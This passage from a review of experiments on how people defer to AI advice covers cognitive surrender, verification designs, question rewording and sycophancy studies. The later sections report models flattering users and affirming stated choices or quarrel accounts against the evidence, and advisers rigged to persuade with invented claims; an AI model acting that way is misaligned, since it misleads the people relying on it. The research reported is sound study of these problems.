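The case for a third system is even weaker. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the researchers' own university, reports their argument that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. But the experiments would have produced the same results if people treat a chatbot like a confident colleague who is good at puzzles, and that explanation needs no new system. In a rival proposal, "System 0", AI shapes thought earlier, by filtering what reaches people before they start to deliberate, as recommendation feeds do. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls System 0 theoretical and says it still lacks direct empirical validation.

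### Saying "I don't know"

In the hospital case, the director could also have told the board that she did not know yet. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would hold back in this way. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details, so a model trained mostly on text tends to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model the question. In the later experiments, they saw one of three recorded answers from the model. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I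 don't know".

In the second experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. The figures in the first experiment were similar, at 36% and 6%. In the three larger experiments that followed, participants who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right alone and 9.2% with the AI. In one of those experiments, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

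A participant who copied all 18 recorded answers would score at most about 11%, close to the 9.2%, because the scorers accepted something in two of them, a green turtle and a white football shirt. People working alone answered fewer questions but got more of them right, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some participants dropped answers they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the AI's.

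Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In those three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment, payment raised accuracy with the AI from 10% to 17%, and participants consulted it slightly less often. But paid participants with the AI still declined only 2% of the time. At those rates, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without the AI.

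The researchers wondered whether people had forgotten about the money, so in the next experiment they repeated the payment rule with every question. Participants with the AI then declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment, while paid participants without the AI declined 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results hardly changed. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI reduces people's willingness to hold back but not their ability to. That fits the data, although the most anyone could win or lose was 60 cents, and larger sums might have had a larger effect.

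### Was it reasonable to defer?

An obvious objection to both studies is that they mostly measure the reputation chatbots have earned elsewhere. The participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the chatbot or picked questions it would get wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on puzzles has good reason to expect a right answer, and if they expect the chatbot to be right 80% of the time, they should be about 80% confident after reading the answer.

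Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person. Their results support the objection more than they mention. The chatbot in Study 1 was set up to be wrong about half the time, yet participants who had it got about 51% of the problems right overall, while those working alone got 46%.

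The objection is weaker for the participants who could earn bonuses and received feedback on their errors. They could check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds by adding the two prices, but they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers they read. Overall, they got 63% right with the chatbot and 64% alone, so it no longer improved their accuracy.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether trust is reasonable depends on what a person has reason to believe at the time. The participants never saw the model's name and had no reason to think it worse than others. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant used to those models could reasonably have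 expected better answers. The experiments clearly show how much harm misplaced trust can do, but they don't show that the trust was unreasonable.

A better test would give people evidence about the adviser and see whether they use it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four preregistered experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, after reading a warning that it might not always be correct. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth discussion, it always disagreed with the participant.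 Only some participants learned the right answer after each discussion.

| Share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

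When people received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had misled them, as they should if their deference is rational. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference to how much they relied on it. The bad adviser's apparent advantage in the last row could easily be due to chance.

In the third experiment, participants without feedback often sensed that something was wrong. In the earlier discussions where the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 48% of false claims and 81% of true ones. But they did not become warier of the adviser afterwards. In the second experiment, participants without feedback even rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but still followed both equally.

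The 61% in the top row is the hardest figure to defend as rational. These people had watched the adviser fail all four times, and most of them still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about. Guessing would explain some of this, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Feedback protected participants much better when they had started out confident and correct. In that case 21% followed the bad adviser, which was not reliably above chance.

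Jones and colleagues had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so it was more persistent than an ordinary assistant. In the third experiment, a bare message naming the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of participants, while a conversation persuaded 42%. This suggests that a page and a half of reasons for closing a hospital will sway a reader more than a bare recommendation to close it. The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers who had the same instructions, and participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of discussions and with the humans in 65%. The AI's messages were about four times as long, so the difference may reflect how much it could say in the time as well as any special trust in machines.

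The objection is right that people who accept a wrong answer are not necessarily lazy or irrational, because it is reasonable to start out trusting a tool with a good reputation. But people correct this trust mainly when someone shows them the right answer, and in ordinary work that often happens late or never.

As of early December 2026, no independent group seems to have directly replicated Shaw and Nave's experiments. The other two studies used different questions, models and instructions. They support the general finding that people accept many wrong answers from AI, but they give no reason to expect figures of 73% or 80% elsewhere.

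### Confidence without accuracy

In all three studies, AI advice made people more confident in answers that were often wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, participants' average confidence on questions they had been unsure of rose from 21% before the fifth discussion to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

This matters for verification because doubt is what usually prompts people to check. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants were about as confident when the chatbot had been set to be wrong as when it had been set to be right. The answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be right, but their confidence gave them little warning that the chatbot had misled them. If the director feels certain after reading the reply, she has learned little about whether the 11 minutes is correct, and she may be less inclined to open the ambulance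 logs. Researchers have tested several designs for getting people to check anyway.

### Small problems with known answers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people recruited online, with little or no money at stake. They answered five to seven questions with help, and the discussions in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. A health director has weeks to decide, a professional reputation to protect and colleagues who may object. The payment results suggest that she would check more than the participants did. But her problem is much harder to check than the price of a ball, and nobody will tell her the right answer afterwards. It isn't clear which difference matters more. Trials that gave physicians wrong advice come closer to her situation.

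A single session also can't show what happens to people who use AI every day. They might learn where it fails, or lose the skill to notice its mistakes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's distinction to students' mathematics work outside the laboratory. It reports that students retained less knowledge when they used generative AI, a decline that calculators and search engines had not produced. It attributes the decline to students surrendering the reasoning itself. This is plausible, but the study infers it from what students did and retained, without observing how they thought.

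The biggest limitation of these experiments is that researchers can plant wrong answers only to questions that have right ones. The experiments therefore can't show whether people adopt an AI's values as readily as they accept its arithmetic. The researchers also chose every question, so participants couldn't ask a better one.

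## Experiments on getting people to verify

Researchers have tried to get people to check an AI's answers by making them think first, hedging the AI's wording, and showing them evidence. They often judge a design by whether people reject more wrong answers. But people who have just become suspicious of the AI will also reject more wrong answers, along with many right ones.

Suppose the county office's staff accept 80% of a model's wrong answers and 95% of its right ones, and the model is wrong 5% of the time. A warning on the screen lowers both acceptance rates by 20 points. Over 1,000 answers, the staff reject 10 more wrong answers and 190 more right ones. Some of those 190 will be accepted after a second look, but each one takes up somebody's time. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would let the staff reject the extra 10 without the extra 190. It raises the detection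 rate d in the formula for a human check without raising the false-alarm rate f, whereas general distrust raises both.

### Making people think first

Research on AI advice borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it includes checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people usually follow or ignore an AI based on a general view of its competence, rather than judging each suggestion on its merits. An explanation may therefore raise their trust regardless of its content. A forcing design interrupts this habit at the moment of decision.

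In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three groups each had a different forcing design: one chose first and could then revise, one waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one had to click a button to see it.

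The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so an office that adopted one might mostly help the staff who were already inclined to check.

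Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a test of forcing designs against hallucinations as evidence that such designs can make automation bias worse. One plausible reason for these failures is that a pause provides no new information, so someone who can't judge a patient's risk of violence unaided still can't after waiting 30 seconds.

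Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions in longer tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed a language model's plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan (argument analysis). Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed (hypothesis testing). A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

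The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The result therefore supports choosing questions about assumptions over what-if questions, but it gives only weak support for using either.

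A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for the task and for participants' traits, contradicts two of the raw results. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results, but in this analysis its odds of judging a draft correctly are less than half the control group's. The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people did worse on flawed drafts. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the assumptions group did do better than the control group. Until someone settles this, the experiment can't show that asking people to look for assumptions works better than asking them nothing.

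The question takes little effort to ask, and participants found answering it less mentally demanding than answering both kinds of question. A health director who asked what the closure plan assumed might notice that it treats the mountain pass as open all year.

### Hedged answers

An AI's hedges can also show people when to check its answers. If it hedges mostly on wrong answers, users can check the hedged answers and accept the rest, which improves discrimination between right and wrong answers. Hedges unrelated to the AI's errors only make users more doubtful.

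In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 participants medical questions. Some participants had help from an AI that could preface its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and participants could also consult other sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such wording reduces overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) notes, however, that people with the AI checked other sources less than people without it. Web searches made them more accurate, but they still scored lower overall than people who had no AI.

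Warren and colleagues' experiment shows how signalling uncertainty can change how much people doubt an AI without helping them find its errors. They asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one about whether a windmill could ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents it had relied on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group got neither.

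The researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so participants could not use the percentage to judge whether the model was right. They still used its verdict more often when certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). Outside the experiment, a model's certainty may track its errors better, and using its verdict more when certainty is high would then be sensible. An office would have to test this on its own questions before relying on the percentages.

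Explaining the uncertainty in words did not reliably help either. People used wrong verdicts 32% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 39% with the verdict explanation and 36% with neither, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing, a problem that a plain percentage does not have.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

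In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each while thinking aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with nine of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. The researchers then had them repeat the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

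Checking sources seemed more useful. In one problem, a person puts a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant at first thought its answer was right, but then opened the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Across both rounds, participants got the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

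The follow-up experiment tested these features on 308 people. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both.

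| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links helped people tell the two apart, making them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When Theta gave both an explanation and links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither, so the explanation cancelled most of the links' protection.

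The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have scored 69% with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Encouraging people to accept answers helps when most answers are right. But participants could have scored 90% by accepting everything, so using their own judgement would have lowered their score with any combination of explanations and links.

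When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links also added about half a minute to a task that otherwise took less than a minute. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened one. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened at least one still got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who opened none. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to click.

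Contradictions in an explanation may also warn people that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People accepted the wrong answer 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself, so most of the time they either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer despite it. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

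### Why a wrong answer gains from its explanation

Explanations can help people find errors only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

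An explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes Warren and colleagues' experiment, Sun (2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation seems sensible to a reader, helps the reader with the task, and reflects the model's actual computation. An explanation can seem sensible without helping the reader or reflecting the computation. This can happen with highlights of important input words, written rationales and step-by-step reasoning.

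Explanations can also reduce checking. In Warren and colleagues' study, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants who read an explanation may have felt they had already read the evidence.

Citations can also persuade people who don't open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. Adding links to an unexplained wrong answer also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though fewer of them accepted the wrong answer. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements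 that their sources did not support. Many people never click on citations, so even these would still look credible to them.

People can read superficially even with documents in front of them. Warren and colleagues did not tell participants who had written each document, and some took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable.

Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' hard mazes. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied a different kind of difficulty. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with advice from a simple text classifier. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the advice highlighted. A biography counted as difficult if people working without the AI disagreed about the profession.

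The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies, but not on hard ones. An ambiguous biography, unlike a complicated maze, can't be resolved by effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against, which would mean that explanations protect people least on the questions where they most want advice.

Designers can sometimes give users something to check an AI's work against. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which an AI divided a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them verify and steer the work. Similarly, a model could list the ambulance journeys it used for the 11-minute estimate. The director could then check a few against the logs without repeating the whole calculation.

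### Who decides to check

Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people looked anything up, whereas many studies of checking ask them afterwards. Their 199 participants installed a browser extension that logged the address of every page they visited during the task, but not what they read there. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. A button next to the answer opened a web search, and participants could also use any other source.

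Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. 82 participants opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never opened any. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to send more messages to the same chatbot. They measured trust after the task, so checking may also have changed how much people trusted chatbots. People who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did not check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

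Participants also rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot, and their responses gave the clearest example of general distrust in these experiments. When they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much more likely to reject its answer, whether right or wrong. This doubt raised their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but lowered it more when the chatbot was right, and overall it was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

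Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not reliably change how often people checked or how many questions they got right, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, because the estimated effects on agreement with right and wrong answers are almost the same size. Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as specific to wrong answers because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

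Some 41% of participants checked the AI's answer to at least one question with another AI source, such as a different chatbot or a search engine's AI summary. Between 18% and 25% did so on any single question. People who made a habit of this were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest it as a strategy. But individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. If the second AI was catching errors, their accuracy should have been higher on those questions. Perhaps they saved the extra checking for the hardest questions, or perhaps people who consult several AI systems are better at such tasks.

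Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer from the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly name elephants. Someone who searched the web could easily find a page with the same mistake, which would not help them catch it, just as adding reviewers does not help if they all read the same report.

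These participants probably checked more than people normally do. They knew the extension was logging their visits, and most people who started the survey left once they learned about it. Convenience also affects how much people check. About two thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened every document when the documents were on the same screen as the verdict, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases that included one.

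### Effort and popularity

People feel the effort of checking immediately, but they seldom learn which mistakes it prevented. This probably explains much of the dislike that Buçinca and colleagues found. They compare it to the finding that students preferred passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, but learned more from demanding ones.

People can also prefer designs that don't help them. Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the two forcing questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance. Kim and colleagues' participants were much more satisfied with answers that included an explanation. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. A company that chose features by user satisfaction would therefore keep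 the explanations and drop the forcing designs. Kim and colleagues suspect that something similar has already happened in training, because people tend to prefer longer answers.

### Ranking the designs by whether they help people detect errors

Only the first two designs below have good evidence that people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The order of the others is less certain.

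1. **Prompt feedback on earlier answers.** Feedback combined with bonuses had this effect in Shaw and Nave's third study, but few offices can supply it quickly.
2. **Links to relevant, accurate sources.** In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Putting the documents on the same screen seems to get more people to open them, but Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so their experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's judgement.
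3. **Explanations that make checking easy.** These reduced overreliance in hard mazes and on easy biographies. Zhang and colleagues analysed only the cases where the advice was wrong, so their result can't rule out general distrust.
4. **Visible contradictions.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this rests on three questions. No right answer in the experiment came with a contradictory explanation, so the effect on right answers is unknown.
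5. **Cognitive forcing.** Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced overreliance, but later experiments found no benefit or even harm. It is likely to work best when people know enough to form a useful answer of their own.
6. **Expressions of uncertainty.** These change how readily people accept answers. They improve detection only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong.
7. **General distrust.** In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but lost more by rejecting right ones. The same distrust would do more damage with a better model.

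## Experiments on reformulating the question

Checking an answer, even perfectly, does not change the question. The county health director's question included a clause about money that acted as a presupposition, a claim assumed to be true. The clause made the decision look financial and hinted at her view. Her question also left out every option between closing the hospital and keeping it as it is, as well as facts she could have supplied, such as the icy pass. A model may ask for the missing facts. If it doesn't, it can only fill the gap with what is typical of rural hospitals, and its reply will look just as complete.

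### Five versions of the hospital question

The director could put the question in several ways and compare the replies.

| Version | Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "Should we close our rural hospital, given that it loses money every year?" | What the model recommends when it can guess her view |
| Neutral | "Our county can keep its 20-bed hospital as it is, run an emergency-only unit, share surgeons with the next county, or close it. Compare these options using the attached accounts and ambulance logs." | Whether closure still wins without the hint and against more options |
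| Opposite | "Should we keep our rural hospital open, given that patients would have to travel further without it?" | Whether the model will support either side on request |
| Decomposed | "What would closure save, and from which budget lines? How much longer would each valley wait for an ambulance in January? Who would lose which services?" | Which parts she can check, and what is left over as a value judgement |
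| "What would change this conclusion?" | "You recommended closure. Which facts, if they were different, would make another option better, and where could I check them?" | What the recommendation depends on |

If the leading and opposite versions produce different recommendations, one for closing the hospital and one for keeping it, the wording is determining the answer, and neither reply should carry much weight. If both produce a recommendation to close, her hint probably didn't cause it, but the recommendation could still be wrong. Rewording only tests whether an answer is stable, so a mistaken 11-minute figure might turn up in all five replies.

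Answers can also differ by chance, because the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Before the director attributes a difference to the wording, she should ask each version of the question two or three times, in separate conversations so that earlier replies don't influence later ones.

The reply to "What would change this conclusion?" should be tested separately, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what drives its output. If the reply lists an ambulance delay of more than 30 minutes as a reason to keep the hospital, the person asking can add a 35-minute delay to the neutral version of the question and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the list was a poor guide to the model's behavior, though its facts may still be worth checking.

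### How wording changes a model's answer

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the simplest rewording, asking instead of asserting, in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with negative and third-person versions. The researchers put the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. Two models graded every reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery and excessive agreement.

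Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user expressed more certainty, from statement to belief to conviction. The researchers then told the model to turn an assertion into a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy more than telling it to respond "without being sycophantic" did. The reduction was largest when a separate model rewrote the assertion and passed on only the question, so that the answering model never saw the user's opinion.

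Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a bare question contains no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no right answers, so lower scores don't show that the replies were more accurate. Even so, the result supports the easy habit of asking a question instead of stating an opinion. This would not have helped the director, who had already asked a question and needed to remove the clause that revealed her view.

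In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) compared different ways of asking 106 models about 20 personal choices. Each choice was between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, or renting or buying a home. Parikh presented both options in turn as the user's pick, and the models could answer only yes or no.

| Share of "yes" answers | Plain question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
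|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Luna and Willow can't each be better than the other, so a consistent model would say yes to "Is it the better choice?" at most half the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 points to about 72%, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. At that rate, models must have endorsed both options at least 44% of the time (72 + 72 − 100 = 44). In those cases, a person who had settled on Luna and another who had settled on Willow would both have been told they had made the better choice.

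A yes to "Should I go with Luna?" may not mean that the model prefers Luna, because both names could be good enough. Likewise, a yes to the director's "Should we close our rural hospital?" may mean only that closure is defensible, which she could probably have worked out herself. Naming both options lowered agreement substantially, which is the best experimental support for the neutral version of her question. But the models often said no to both options, and a one-word no could be a refusal to choose.

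Sounding unsure may not draw a franker answer from a model. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy towards confident users, but nearly every model in Parikh's experiment agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". This is partly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is true of either name. Many newer models also agree less often when the user adds "right?" to the plain question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with the plain question, and 14 points more often with "maybe?". Parikh argues that such models react to the form of the sentence and not to the user's evident wish for agreement, since they readily agree with someone who has "settled on" a choice. It is therefore safer for users to leave out their preference than to soften it.

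Some of this agreement comes from training. Parikh also tested four families of open models whose developers had published versions from before and after the later stages of training, including training on people's preferences. Those stages increased agreement with a stated choice in all four families. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training increased the effect of stating a choice from 19 to 42 points.

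One-word answers about cat names are very different from a page-and-a-half reply about a hospital. A longer reply can list objections and still agree, or agree with so many reservations that the agreement means little. The experiments show that wording changes what a model produces, but neither included users, so they don't show that people who reword their questions make better decisions.

### What agreement does to the person

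Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreeable advice affects people. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were at fault. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

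Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn conversation with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among other participants, who imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no reliable difference, and neither did whether participants thought a person had written it.

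Everyone in these experiments received either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one, so the difference between the groups could come partly from criticism making people humbler, not only from agreement making them surer. Either way, which model people got affected how they saw a conflict they had been through.

An earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests one reason. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user who describes a quarrel has usually left out most of the other person's side, and an agreeable reply doesn't supply it. An obvious reformulation, which Cheng and colleagues did not test, is to write the question as the other person would. The director could describe the closure as a resident of the far valley might, and see whether the recommendation or its reasons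 change.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and were keener to use it again. People tend to rephrase a question when an answer disappoints them, so users who get sycophantic answers may see little reason to rephrase, even though they need to most.

Sycophancy is less common in ordinary use than these experiments might suggest, but it is more common in certain subjects. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate, from an automatic classifier, that 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance included sycophantic behaviour. The figure was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

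### Facts that people leave out

A neutral question can still leave out the most important fact. A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, in which members of the public used language models on medical scenarios, shows how much can depend on including that fact. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, models such as GPT-4o had achieved near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, but the collaboration between people and models failed when real people asked for advice.

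Bean's team read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, and that neither standard tests nor simulated patients had predicted the problems that arose with real users.

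An exam question hides this problem because its author has already picked out the relevant facts. A patient has to do that job, and then decide what to make of the reply. Roughly:

chance of a right decision = P(person gives the needed facts) × P(model is right, given those facts) × P(person follows a right answer)

With invented figures of 70%, 95% and 75%, the person decides correctly about half the time, although the model alone would score 95%. (This ignores people who reach the right decision by luck or by overruling a wrong answer.) A better model could raise the result to at most about 53%, while a person who always supplied the needed facts would raise it to 71%. The 30 conversations show that both people and the model contributed to the shortfall, but they can't show how much each contributed. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and one that asks good follow-up questions could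 recover some of the missing facts.

Telling people to write fuller questions may not help much, because they often don't know which facts matter. The director left out the icy pass because it hadn't occurred to her that an average could hide it. She might have remembered it if someone had asked about winter.

### Systems that question the person

Some researchers have built systems that respond to a person's reasoning instead of giving an answer. Zhang and Reicherts describe an investment experiment that compared the two approaches. One system, RecommendAI, suggested a set of funds with a short explanation of each. The other, ExtendAI, asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then added comments on what they had overlooked. With ExtendAI, participants built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions.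 With RecommendAI, they tended to blame the system when they disliked the result. Preferences were evenly split, though, and participants found RecommendAI's ideas fresher. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that help works best while a plan is still forming, because people who have already settled on one find it hard to accommodate objections.

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) went further by having the system examine the person's reasons one at a time. Participants judged whether a house in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. In one of the paper's examples, a participant predicts a high price because of the living area and the good overall condition, and is 76% confident. The system estimates a 67% chance of a high price from those two facts alone. It then finds that adding the number of bedrooms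 would raise its estimate by 11 percentage points.

It first asks how the participant's confidence would change if they took the bedrooms into account, and only then shows the change in its own confidence, next to the change in the records of past sales. It also looks for cited reasons that weaken the case, and for a different price category that other features would support. It never gives its own prediction.

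The experiment had 402 participants. Some worked alone, some received ordinary recommendations, some saw evidence for and against each category, and some used the questioning system.

| | Ordinary recommendations | Questioning system |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up with the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Did not end up with the AI's answer when it was right | 20% | 28% |

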